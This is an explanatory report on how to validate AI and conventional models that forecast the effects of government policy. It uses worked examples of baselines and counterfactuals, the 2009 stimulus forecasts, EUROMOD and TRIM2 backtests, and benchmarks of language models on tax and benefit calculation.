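# Validating AI systems that forecast the consequences of government policy

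## What a policy forecast claims and which systems make one

A policy forecast is an estimate of what will happen if a government adopts a measure such as a tax cut, a new benefit or a tariff. Finance ministries, central banks and parliamentary budget offices have made these estimates with computer models for decades. Researchers now also use artificial intelligence, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Validating a forecasting system means collecting the evidence that would justify relying on its output. This is unusually hard for policy forecasts because of what they predict.

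A policy forecast describes the difference between two futures, one in which the government adopts a measure and one in which it doesn't. The forecast for the future without the measure is the baseline, and the difference between the two outcomes is the policy effect. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can observe the outcome under the choice the government did not make, which is called the counterfactual.

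The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, publishes baseline projections as a fixed benchmark for measuring those bills. The projections assume that existing law will not change and, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes". An estimate built on such a benchmark is a conditional forecast of what will happen if the government adopts the stated policy and the stated circumstances (growth, prices, population) come about. Often these conditions are not met. The National Academies' *Validation*, a 1991 chapter on the models behind US welfare policy, adds that legislatures frequently enact something other than what the analysts modelled, which leaves no outcome to compare directly with the estimate.

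### One forecast, worked through

Suppose a ministry plans to let people keep more of their unemployment benefit when they take part-time work. Its analysts forecast that unemployment next year will be 5.0% without the change and 4.7% with it, a policy effect of −0.3 percentage points. The government makes the change, but there is a recession that the baseline forecast did not include, and unemployment reaches 5.8%.

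The forecast of the level missed by 1.1 points. That miss has two parts, though. Write $\hat{b}$ and $\hat{e}$ for the forecast baseline and effect, and $b$ and $e$ for the true ones. Then

$$(b + e) - (\hat{b} + \hat{e}) = (b - \hat{b}) + (e - \hat{e}) = 1.1$$

and the statistics office measures only the sum $b + e$. There is one equation and there are two unknowns, so very different stories fit the same 5.8%:

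| Unemployment without the change (unobserved) | True policy effect | The forecast of −0.3 was |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | −0.3 points | exactly right |
| 5.8% | none | wrong |
| 5.5% | +0.3 points | wrong even in direction |

To choose between the rows, the ministry needs outside evidence on what the recession would have done by itself, perhaps from similar regions that kept the old benefit. The policy's effect may also depend on the recession, because a rule that draws people into part-time work does less when few employers are hiring. If so, even solid evidence that the rule had no effect in a recession would not show whether −0.3 was right for the ordinary year the analysts had in mind.

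A bad forecast can look accurate for the same reason. If no recession comes and unemployment falls to 4.7%, as the ministry predicted, an export boom might have lowered it to that level anyway. In that case, the benefit change had no effect, and the forecast matched the outcome only because two errors of 0.3 points cancelled out.

Something close to the recession case happened in the United States. In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to the incoming Obama administration, forecast that a stimulus package would cut unemployment in late 2010 from 8.8% to 7.0%. Mark Zandi of Moody's Economy.com expected nearly the same effect, about 2 points, but from a baseline of 11%. *Economic Analysis in Support of Economic Recovery & Reinvestment Act* (2009), a briefing in support of the bill, pointed out that both could be right about the effect. If Zandi's baseline was the better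 one, unemployment with the package could be about as high as the Obama team had projected without it.

Unemployment stood at 10% that December, and the House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) declared that the law had failed to deliver. A chart from the Senate Finance Committee (2010) later plotted the actual rate, 9.6% in August 2010, against the White House's two forecast paths. Both compare unemployment levels. Using them to measure the law's effect requires accepting the 8.8% baseline, which would mean that the stimulus raised unemployment by most of a percentage point. It is far more likely that the baseline was wrong. Federal Reserve staff had made a similar mistake in December 2008, when they forecast a peak of 8.2% with a much smaller stimulus, as Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic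 and Correct Side of Forecast Consensus* recounts.

That doesn't show that the 1.8-point estimate was right. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2014) estimates the reduction in the last quarter of 2010 at 0.3 to 1.9 points, which puts Romer and Bernstein's figure near the top of the range. But even five years after the law passed, the high end of that range was more than six times the low end. CBO based the range on economic models and the record of earlier policies, because what would have happened without the law "cannot be observed" and the new data added little.

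Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) conclude in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that policy simulations can't be validated by their accuracy, the usual test of a prediction. This is too strong as a general rule, since a randomised trial or a good comparison group can estimate a population's unobserved outcome under the alternative policy. But a tester can run both futures only in an artificial world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this by copying a simulated world, changing one thing in the copy (a switch of government to a republic, or 500 extra in the treasury) and scoring language models' forecasts against what then happens there. In a small pilot with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts became much worse when the question included the switch of government. An empty condition in its place made almost no difference, so the "if" wording was probably not the cause.

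### How conventional models get from a policy to a number

In microsimulation, the analyst applies the current rules and then the proposed rules to each household or firm in a sample, and adds up the differences. The teaching text *Microsimulation* works through an invented tax credit of $3,000 for a family with one child, less ten cents for every dollar of income above $20,000. A one-child family on $34,000 gets $1,600. A reform that starts the reduction at the first dollar, and ends the credit for families with no income, leaves that family with no credit. Across 59,148 families from a US survey, the reform costs the poorest tenth $374 on average and the third-poorest tenth $557. The richest four tenths lose nothing because they were not receiving the credit. This calculation leaves out changes in behaviour, which the ministry's analysts must add to reach a figure for unemployment. They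 usually do so with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity, such as hours worked, caused by a one per cent change in another. They take elasticities from other research, and these add considerable uncertainty to the forecast.

An equilibrium model covers a whole economy, with equations for what industries produce and what households buy. Its prices and quantities adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Modellers first calibrate it by choosing parameters so that it reproduces the data of a base year. Then they change an input and solve it again, and the policy effect is the difference between the two solutions. *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling* (Mukashov, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of Kenya from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), with 46 sectors, ten household groups and 2019 as its base year.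 In this model, a 20% fall in cereal productivity lowers national output by 0.83%. Food prices rise, which cushions rural households that sell crops, and the urban poor lose most. Results also depend on "closure rules", the modeller's choices about what may adjust. One rule keeps all workers employed and lets wages change, while another fixes wages and lets the number of jobs change. A ministry that wants to forecast unemployment needs a rule that lets unemployment change.

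Agent-based models do not require markets to clear. The modeller writes rules of behaviour for many separate households, firms or banks, lets them interact, and records the resulting totals. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) describes the classic example, Thomas Schelling's work of the 1970s, in which slight preferences about neighbours were enough to produce stark segregation on a checkerboard. To evaluate a policy, the modeller runs the artificial economy with and without the measure, usually many times because the results depend partly on chance, and compares the averages. Some of these models are very simple. *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (2015) covers an economy with no capital, growth or financial sector, in which a central bank adjusts the interest rate to meet employment and inflation targets. Its aim is to find out when the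 economy is stable, which is very different from forecasting a figure such as 0.3 points for a real country.

In practice, analysts combine the methods. *Our Mission*, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a microsimulation linked to a model of household and business decisions that projects output and wages.

### Where AI comes in

The simplest way to forecast a policy's effects is to ask a language model. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested this on 40 past policies whose effects published research had established. Accuracy ranged from 67.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for its later GPT-5.2, both now superseded. These scores do not measure forecasting, because the research was published by 2020 and was prominent enough that the models had probably seen it in training. Such prior access to the outcomes is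 called leakage. A forecasting test needs policies whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. The experiment does show that accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. On questions with three possible answers, accuracy was 94% when the prompt required a list of causal channels first. It fell to 34.2%, about what guessing would give, when the prompt cited an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect.

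A language model can also simulate the people a policy affects. Researchers give it a description of a person and a situation, collect the simulated person's answer or action, and feed many of these responses into a larger simulation. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), the simulated behaviour drives the spread of a disease. The researchers first gave the system the policies that governments went on to adopt, but withheld data on later hospital admissions. They then replaced those policies with alternatives. Only the run with the real policies can be compared with an actual outcome, but a minister would want the runs with the alternatives.

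In a third arrangement, the language model operates a conventional model, which does the calculation. IFPRI's system, RIAPA-AI, turns a question in ordinary words into inputs for the Kenyan equilibrium model, has separate software solve the equations, and writes a report from the results. Mukashov and colleagues had three senior economists grade the answers. They judged all of RIAPA-AI's correct, against 60.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro working without the equilibrium model. However, the economists graded whether the answers made economic sense, and nobody compared the answers with later events in Kenya. If the equilibrium model is wrong about Kenya, RIAPA-AI will repeat the error even when it operates the model correctly. Society in Silico describes the same division of labour at PolicyEngine, where a tax and benefit microsimulation does the calculations and Claude explains them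 to the user.

AI can also search for a policy instead of evaluating a proposed one. *The AI Economist* (2021) uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on two levels. Simulated workers learn how much to work under a given tax schedule, while a simulated planner learns which schedule does best on a chosen measure of social welfare. Recommending that schedule implies a forecast that it would outperform the others, but the search establishes this only inside the simulator. Its developers say in a companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), that they "do not endorse" using the learned policies for actual policymaking. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) make a language model the planner in six standard macroeconomic models,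 which they call "not an oracle for the real economy". The arrangements can also overlap, as in *LLM Economist* (2025), where language models play both the taxpayers and the planner.

### The separate claims in one forecast

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends three questions about any AI system: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Policy forecasts need this treatment because a single one usually bundles several claims. The ministry's might contain all of these:

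| Claim | The ministry's version | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The change lowers unemployment | Past reforms with a well-established sign, some of them surprising |
| Ranking | It does more than a training scheme at the same cost | Tests of both options on the same outcome |
| Size | The reduction is 0.3 points | Measured effects, compared in magnitude |
| Distribution | Most of the gain goes to parents | Measured effects for each group |
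| Uncertainty | There is a 90% chance of a reduction between 0.1 and 0.5 points | Many forecasts with stated ranges, and a count of the misses |

Even a forecast of direction needs a threshold for what counts as no change. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) has language models forecast how rule changes affected activity in a fact-checking scheme on the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers estimated the counterfactual statistically and labelled anything within 20% of it "stable". By that standard, the ministry's effect, 0.3 points off a baseline of 5.0, would count as stable. The study's 40 questions come from only five policy events, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

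A model can rank policies correctly even if it gets the size of their effects wrong, for example by doubling every effect. But calling one policy the best requires a criterion, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's ranking of tax schedules depends on which measure of welfare the researchers choose. The ranking also depends on people responding only in the ways the simulation includes.

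A forecast of size can be either a level or a difference. The National Academies consider differences safer, because an error that affects the runs with and without the policy equally disappears in the subtraction. This helps the ministry, which is adjusting an existing benefit, but it would help much less with an entirely new programme, where there is no current version for the errors to cancel against.

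The Kenyan cereals example shows that two forecasts can roughly agree on the size of a loss but disagree on who bears it. Without the equilibrium model, Gemini estimated that national output would fall by 1 to 2 percentage points, not far from the equilibrium model's 0.83%. But Gemini predicted that rural households would be hit hardest, while the equilibrium model predicted that the urban poor would be. If the equilibrium model is right, a government that relied on Gemini's forecast after checking only the output figure would have sent relief to the wrong people.

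Policy forecasts often don't state their uncertainty. The economist Kenneth Arrow complained in 1980 that models used for policy came with no error band. CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes and tries to explain how uncertain its estimates are. A single reform can't show whether stated ranges are accurate, because even sound 90% ranges miss the true effect one time in ten. To check them, the ministry would need dozens of forecasts with ranges and a credible estimate of the true effect for each.

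## Checking the rules, the code and the starting totals

Measuring dozens of true policy effects would take the ministry years, but it can run two quicker checks before any policy changes. The first, verification, checks that a model correctly computes what its makers intended, for example that it applies current law properly to a given household. The second checks whether the model, run on the whole sample, reproduces what the government already spends and collects, which it can fail to do even if its code is correct.

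### How EUROMOD's developers check it

EUROMOD, a microsimulation model of taxes and benefits in every EU country, runs on household income surveys. A team at the University of Essex built it, and the European Commission began taking it over in 2017. Sutherland and Figari (2013, *EUROMOD*) and Sutherland (2018, *Quality Assessment of Microsimulation Models*) describe how the team checks the model.

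The developers test individual households by comparing the simulated taxes and benefits with the rules. A separate tool lets users invent a household (such as three generations in one home), vary its earnings and check whether a benefit shrinks as the law prescribes. According to the National Academies, analysts of US welfare models similarly pick families with complicated structures and read each record, variable by variable, before and after a run.

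The EUROMOD team also runs the current rules on the whole survey. Each surveyed household has a weight, the number of real households it stands for, so the team can add up how many people receive each benefit and what it costs. They compare both figures with government records, and do the same for each tax. They also compare simulated poverty and inequality with those in the survey's own income data. Both come from the same households, so an unrepresentative sample can't explain a gap between them.

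Comparison with government records is difficult because the survey covers a whole year, while official statistics often count claimants on a single day. Errors can also partly offset each other. If people under-report their earnings, the model computes too little income tax and too little in social contributions. Where those contributions are deductible, the smaller deduction pushes the computed income tax back up, which makes the tax total look more accurate than the earnings data behind it.

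Every year the team publishes a report on each country. The report lists the benefits the model simulates and the assumptions it uses, compares the model's totals with the official ones, and ends with "health warnings" for users.

Sutherland gives no national figures because they soon go out of date, but a separate Finnish model provides an example. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) simulates people's working lives and compares the resulting benefit spending with the actual amounts. Simulated spending on parental leave is close to the actual amount, but spending on housing benefit is €480 million too low. If the missing payments shrank in proportion, a 10% cut to housing benefit would save €48 million more than the model predicted. Simulated spending on basic pensions is also too low, probably because real careers are shorter than the simulated ones. The model also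 pays student allowance to students of all ages without checking whether they qualify.

In EUROMOD, many of the gaps arise because people don't behave as the law assumes. Some don't claim benefits they are entitled to and others evade tax, so applying the rules to everyone produces totals that are too high. Other gaps come from missing survey data. The survey has no medical records and little on past contributions, so EUROMOD can't be used to determine who qualifies for disability benefits or most contributory pensions. It copies the amounts people reported receiving instead, so it can't simulate a change in who qualifies. The ministry wants to reform unemployment benefit, which EUROMOD simulates in every country, but the model uses the results in its starting totals only where they match the official figures well.

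### Why a good match can mislead

Modellers can close these gaps by adjusting the model, but then the match is no longer evidence that the model is accurate. EUROMOD makes such an adjustment in countries where many people don't claim benefits. If official records show that 70% of entitled households claim a benefit, the model picks 70% of the entitled households at random and pays only those. The number of claimants is then right by construction, but spending may still be wrong, because people with small entitlements are probably the least likely to claim, and a random draw includes too many of them.

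This correction has a bigger problem when a reform makes a benefit more or less generous, because Sutherland and Figari generally assume that the share of people who claim it stays the same. If a government doubles a benefit, more people will probably apply for it, and the correction mostly ignores them. Sutherland also warns that adjusting a model to match national totals can make its estimates of policy changes less accurate, and that if the adjustments are hidden, the match is a misleading guide to the model's quality. EUROMOD's corrections for evasion and unclaimed benefits are therefore documented, and users can switch them off.

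Even when a model matches the starting totals without adjustment, the match doesn't show how well it predicts people's responses to a new policy. Suppose the ministry builds two versions of its model that apply the same rules to the same survey and reproduce today's benefit spending exactly. One assumes that nobody will change their working hours when the rule on part-time work changes. The other assumes that one claimant in twenty will take a part-time job. Only the second version forecasts a fall in unemployment, but the ministry can't find out which is more accurate by checking them against the current rules, because neither assumption affects the totals until the rule changes.

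For hypothetical reforms, Sutherland leaves users to judge the quality of the estimates. When a government has adopted a reform, there may be an official estimate to compare with, but it usually comes from another microsimulation model.

### Language models as tax and benefit calculators

A language model asked to cost a reform also needs to get the current law right. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple, invented US tax returns. The models were given all the facts they needed and asked to complete the main form. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every scored line right on 32% of returns. It got 81% of individual lines right, though a single mistake can make many later lines wrong.

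Some of these mistakes would do little harm in a policy forecast because they barely affect a national total. For one taxpayer with a taxable income of $26,000, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates and got $2,789. The correct answer was $2,792, because the official instructions require a table that gives a single figure for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. Allowing errors of up to $5 a line raised Gemini's score to 52%. Mistakes about eligibility do much more harm. The models consistently failed on parts of the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers. These errors affect the same kinds of household each time, so a larger sample doesn't remove them.

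Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, ran a version of the test for the 2025 tax year on models that were current in September 2026. They also had the models write a program to calculate the tax, in place of doing the sums themselves. The table gives the share of returns with no errors:

| Model | Unaided | With web search | Program, first attempt | Program, after the model debugged it |
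|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% |

The unaided and web-search scores are all multiples of 2%, and the program scores are all multiples of 2.5%, so the researchers probably used 50 returns for the first two and 40 for the programs. That would make the comparison inexact, but the gap in scores is too large for this to explain. The models' unaided calculation has improved surprisingly little since 2025, while the programs they write are now close to perfect on these returns.

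Access to official guidance can also help. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 cases in which the model fills in a workbook, consults tax guidance and can question a simulated taxpayer about missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases. Access to the guidance raised this share by 7.3 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 81.8% of cases. The stronger models' errors cluster in a few areas, such as the deduction for medical and dental costs, where Opus 5.5's error rate was 5.2 times its average.

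Identifying which rule applies seems to be harder for AI models than doing the arithmetic. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), a test on US corporate tax, the top score was about 88% on calculations, but no model exceeded 74% on questions about which rules and rulings apply. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers SNAP, the US food benefit, and mostly tests advice rather than calculation. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in October 2026, at 77%. Models did worse on local procedures and on some recent changes in the law, such as those to immigrants' eligibility. The weakness on recent changes is serious for policy work, where the rules are always new.

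In the original June study, letting models ask follow-up questions raised their scores by about 24 points on average, while web search added only about 4.5. A ministry that simulates a reform on survey data can't ask households follow-up questions, so its analysts have to guess any fact the survey lacks.

### Calling a rules engine instead

A rules engine is conventional software that holds the tax and benefit rules as code. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) compared models working unaided with models that could call PolicyEngine, a microsimulation system, on 14 taxes, benefits and related measures for 100 invented US households. The best unaided model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came within 10% of the right answer 72% of the time. With PolicyEngine, all three models scored 100%, with an average error of zero.

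The second result shows only that the models could call the engine. PolicyEngine also supplied the answer key, so any error in its rules would count as correct. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, the documentation for a later version of the test, states that the reference outputs are "not administrative truth". The test scored the engine's output directly, because an earlier version had picked up the wrong numbers from the models' wordy replies, so it didn't check whether the models would report the answer correctly to a minister. Nor did it check whether they would describe a household correctly to the engine, because the test software filled in the household's details when a model left them out.

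An answer key can be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 random cells from the tax program that Opus 5.5 had written with a reference program. They had an AI system prove that the two versions always give the same result for 43 of the cells. In six of the other seven, the mistake was Opus's. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong: it used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the official instructions.

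Test returns can also miss errors that a reform would expose. Code has branches, which are the alternative paths it takes for different taxpayers. The 51 returns for 2024 ran 98.6% of the cells in the forms but only 73.1% of the branches, and a new policy may push many households into untested branches. Debugging on a few examples can also introduce errors. For 2024, GPT-6's first program was perfect on the test returns, but its debugged version scored 86.3%. The debugging examples, at most two for each form, had covered 44% of the branches.

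One clear advantage of a program is that some of its failures are visible. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models 100 tax cases to answer directly or by writing a program. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 76 correctly and 24 wrongly when it worked directly. Its programs gave 53 correct answers and 13 wrong ones, and the other 34 failed to run. A taxpayer whose program fails can go to an accountant. In a microsimulation, the failures would leave missing results, probably concentrated among complicated households, and the analyst would have to repair them before calculating totals.

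For a national forecast, it is therefore better to have a model write the rules as a program once, have experts check it, and run that program on every household. DAPLab did part of this for its answer key by having an accountant check each of the 3,142 rules against the official source.

### Checking a simulator of the whole economy

A macroeconomic model has no tax form to compare with, so it has to be verified differently. Dubey and colleagues used a language model as the planner in six macroeconomic simulators. For verification, they first removed the language model, then ran ten test cases on two of the simulators. They introduced shocks one at a time and together, and checked that the effects persisted and faded as they should.

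In one case, the researchers applied a standard interest-rate shock. The simulated interest rate started at 16.0% and fell to 13.3% a quarter later, while inflation fell from 7.3% to 5.5%. In another, they applied several shocks at once, which moved output, inflation and interest rates away from their resting values. They conclude that the shocks reached the intended equations and that the software returned a changed economy. This check matters because a wrong sign or unit would make later results wrong, but it isn't evidence that inflation in a real country would fall by 1.8 points.

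The researchers also tried some policies by hand, scoring each by how far the economy ended up from its targets. In a simulated recession, cutting interest rates by 0.5 made the score worse, from 216 to 248. They attributed this to scoring over too short a period for the benefits of the cut to appear. So a sensible policy can score badly because of how users measure success, even when the simulator works as designed.

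The paper has no results yet on whether the language model learns to choose good policies. Its tables for those experiments have "TBD" in place of numbers. The completed evidence covers only the simulator and the scoring.

### When the analysts all agree

Analysts also check whether a model's output looks reasonable and whether other models give similar results. The National Academies call this corroboration, and distinguish it from validation against outside data. It caught a mistake in the 1980s, when two US agencies were estimating the cost of making every state offer welfare to two-parent families with an unemployed parent. One agency used TRIM2, a microsimulation model, which forecast that more single-parent families would also claim welfare. The other agency's model showed no such rise. TRIM2 turned out to treat any state with the two-parent programme as generous and to raise everyone's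 participation as a result, which made little sense for states that Congress was forcing to join.

That error came to light because the models disagreed, so comparing them will not reveal an error they share. For years, the main US models put participation in Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare programme, above 90%. Analysts treated this as fact, and a model that produced a much lower figure would have looked faulty. In March 1981, the Census Bureau made a seemingly minor change to how its survey coded family relationships. The new coding revealed about a million more eligible "subfamilies" (families living within a larger household), who were less likely than others to claim, and the simulated rate dropped to about 80%.

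The true share of eligible families going without welfare was therefore around 20%, about twice what the experts had believed. A forecast of the cost of reaching those families would have been far too low, and every model would have produced the same error. Sutherland describes a similar dependence on assumptions in Britain, where most of the differences between EUROMOD's results and those of two other models came from what users assumed. If the users had made the same assumptions, the models would have agreed much more closely, even if those assumptions were false.

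A language model's answers can also agree and be wrong. Jurayj and colleagues tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts by the same model matched. When OpenAI's older o3 model answered directly, its attempts matched in 58 of the 100 cases, and 17 of those 58 answers were wrong. Requiring a direct answer to match the result of a program worked better, with 10 of 62 accepted answers wrong. For GPT-5, about one in nine accepted answers was wrong with either method.

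## Microsimulation forecasts compared with later outcomes

Comparing forecasts with later events is the most likely way to expose a false belief that all the analysts share. By 1991, few people had done this for microsimulation. The National Academies panel found only 13 validation studies from more than 20 years of government use of these models, and only nine compared a model's output with outside data.

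One of the nine was an official review of TRIM, the predecessor of the welfare model TRIM2. In *An Evaluation of the Use of the Transfer Income Model (TRIM)* (1977), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found errors in the code and no record of test results. TRIM also existed in so many versions that the auditors had difficulty telling which one had produced a particular analysis. If nobody knows which version produced a forecast, comparing the forecast with the outcome reveals little about the model. GAO advised using TRIM to compare the effects of different changes to welfare, but not to estimate a programme's total cost.

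### Sixteen versions of one model

The panel ran its own test of TRIM2 with the Urban Institute, the research organisation that operated the model. The test was a backtest, which runs a model on data from before a past policy and compares the forecast with what followed. The team gave TRIM2 a survey of households in 1983, applied the 1987 rules of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), and compared the output with official records for 1987. *A Validation Experiment with TRIM2* (Cohen, Billard and colleagues, 1991) analyses the results.

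A modeller has to make many choices before TRIM2 can produce such a forecast. The team varied three of them:

- The survey misses some kinds of people more often than others. The modeller can ignore this, or give extra weight to the kinds of household it tends to miss.
- The survey asks about earnings over a year, but AFDC assesses families month by month. TRIM2's current method simulated monthly changes in work and pay. An older and simpler method gave each person at most one spell in work and one out of work.
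- The 1983 households have to stand in for those of 1987, so modellers "age" the data. The team tried four options: leaving the data alone, matching the 1987 population by age, sex and race, matching unemployment as well, and also adjusting incomes for inflation and growth.

Two options for the missing people, two for monthly earnings and four for ageing make 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 versions of the model. The team chose options that a competent analyst might reasonably have used. The forecasts were far apart:

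| Change from 1983 to 1987 | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFDC participants | −213,000 | +293,000 | +98,000 |
| AFDC benefits | +$1.6 billion | +$3.7 billion | +$2.5 billion |

All 16 versions forecast a rise in benefits, but they disagreed about whether the number of participants would rise or fall. The participant forecasts would have looked much more accurate as totals rather than changes. The number of participants actually rose by 2.7%, which implies about 3.6 million in 1983. Adding the forecast changes to that total gives figures for 1987 between 8% too low and 5% too high. Errors of that size might be acceptable for planning next year's budget, but they are too large for deciding whether welfare rolls are about to grow.

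No version performed best on every measure. The version in normal use did comparatively well at predicting family size, marital status and benefit amounts, but comparatively badly at predicting income and the sex of the family head. Because the comparison covered only one four-year period, the panel thought it would be foolish to call any version the best.

The panel also tried a forecast without a model, simply assuming that nothing would change after 1983. This forecast was off by 98,000 for the total number of participants, while the lowest TRIM2 forecast was off by 311,000. It was also more accurate than many of the 16 versions on this and other totals. TRIM2 did much better on most details of who was receiving welfare, such as their race and the size of their benefits, but the 1983 figures for family income were more accurate than those from any of the eight versions that corrected for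 missing people. The test was hard for the model because the rules had changed only modestly while unemployment fell from 8% to 5%. A model would have more room to improve on the no-change assumption after a large reform.

However, the test was easier than real forecasting in one important respect. The team aged the data using the actual 1987 figures for population, unemployment and incomes, which an analyst in 1983 would have had to predict. The team also considered varying how the model decides which eligible families will claim, which probably matters more than monthly earnings, but didn't have the time. *A Validation Experiment with TRIM2* quotes Richard Michel of the Urban Institute, who called these participation adjustments "the core of the model's credibility". The true uncertainty in a TRIM2 forecast was therefore larger than the range in the table.

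Unexpectedly, the comparison also showed that some results for 1987 were more accurate when the model used the 1983 survey than when it used the 1987 survey. Investigation revealed that, with the 1987 survey, the model produced too few eligible families to match the official caseload in eight states, an unusually high number. In Michigan, the number of eligible families had dropped by 22% in a year, which the panel could not fully explain.

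### Finding the size of an error and finding its cause

The experiment compared the 16 forecasts with each other to show how far a forecast moves when the modeller changes an assumption, which is called sensitivity analysis. It also included external validation, comparing the forecasts with the 1987 records to show how far they were from the actual outcome.

A sensitivity analysis can show which modelling choices affect the results. Eight of the versions corrected for missing people and eight did not, with the other choices spread evenly across both groups, so the difference between the two groups' average results isolates the effect of the correction. The same method works for the other choices. The correction and the ageing method both substantially changed most results, while the method for monthly earnings had a much smaller effect. The effect of some choices also depended on others,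 which the team would have missed if it had changed one assumption at a time.

An analyst can do all of this before the government decides, when the information is most useful, but a sensitivity analysis can't reveal an error that all the versions share. For three characteristics (the race of the family head, earnings, and the age of the youngest child), the actual change was outside the range of all 16 forecasts, so it would have been wrong to treat that range as a margin of error.

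External validation catches shared errors, but only after the outcomes are known. It also measures only the model's total error, in which several mistakes may have offset each other. Kenneth Arrow, who complained that policy models came without error bands, proposed testing whole models by forecasting or "hindcasting", and also testing the individual relationships inside them, to learn "where the repair job is needed". The TRIM2 experiment did some of this, at a cost of about $60,000, and took about 1,400 hours of work. It did not produce the error band Arrow wanted, because its 16 versions carry no probabilities and the team did not measure sampling error.

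In a 1988 study that the National Academies panel reviewed, Kormendi and Meguire tested TRIM2 with both a sensitivity analysis and a comparison with later outcomes. They first randomly varied the numbers in the part of the model that predicts who will claim. The model's results typically varied by 4% to 18% for the number of claimants and mostly by less than 3% for total benefits. They then used the model to forecast changes from 1979 to 1985, a period that included large welfare cuts in 1981. The errors were generally 5% to 30% for claimants and 1% to 6% for benefits, so the sensitivity analysis had correctly indicated that the claimant forecast would be the weaker one. This weakness is surprising because TRIM2's operators routinely adjusted its starting data to match the official number of claimants but not official total benefits.

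Doyle and Trippe's 1989 test of another model, MATH, shows that an accurate total can hide errors about particular groups. They simulated the 1984 food stamp programme and ignored any gap smaller than 5% or twice the sampling error, whichever was larger. MATH was accurate on total cost and on the number of households, their size and their income, but it produced too few households that had school-age children and also received cash welfare. They suspected the survey, but the error remained when they used a different one. They also aged data from 1980 to 1984. This improved the characteristics they had deliberately matched to 1984, but left others unchanged or slightly worse, including income relative to the poverty line, which is important for a programme that serves the poor.

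Comparing two complete models is also a kind of sensitivity analysis, and has the same limitation. In 1984 Haveman and Lacker examined two pension models, DYNASIM and PRISM. For 65-year-old men in the year 2000, DYNASIM projected an average private pension of $3,509 and PRISM projected $6,160. Haveman and Lacker lacked the resources to swap parts between the models, so they read through the methods instead. They traced part of the disagreement to the series each model used to raise fixed amounts over time. They estimated that this difference would make PRISM's projected spending on one type of pension nearly 50% higher. They still could not say which model was more reliable, and described both as effectively "black boxes".

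### When errors cancel

The panel trusted estimates of the difference between two policies' effects more than estimates of either policy's effects alone, because errors common to both estimates cancel out. GAO similarly advised using TRIM only to estimate relative effects.

A simple case shows how far this goes. Spending on a benefit is

$$S = N \times p \times b$$

where $N$ is the number of people entitled to it, $p$ the share of them who claim, and $b$ the average payment. Suppose that a million people are entitled, 70% of them claim, and each receives €1,000 a year, so the government spends €700 million. The ministry's model is wrong about one thing: it counts only 900,000 entitled people. It therefore puts current spending at €630 million. The table shows what happens when the ministry uses it to cost three different measures.

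| Measure | True cost | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the payment by 10%, same share claims | €70 million | €63 million | €7 million |
| Raise the payment by 10%, share claiming rises to 75% | €125 million | €63 million | €62 million |
| Create a new benefit of €1,100, claimed by 70% | €770 million | €693 million | €77 million |

For the simple 10% rise, subtraction reduces the model's error from €70 million or more on total spending to €7 million on the cost of the change. That estimate is still 10% too low, because the model understates spending by the same proportion before and after the reform, so it understates the difference by that proportion too. The error would cancel completely only if the model had left out a fixed amount of spending that the reform doesn't affect.

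With a new benefit, the whole error remains. When a higher payment leads more people to claim, the model makes a new error that is absent from its calculation for the current policy, so subtracting that calculation can't remove it. This is worse than miscounting the entitled people, since the estimated cost is about half what it should be. The mistake is realistic because models, including EUROMOD, commonly hold the share of claimants constant.

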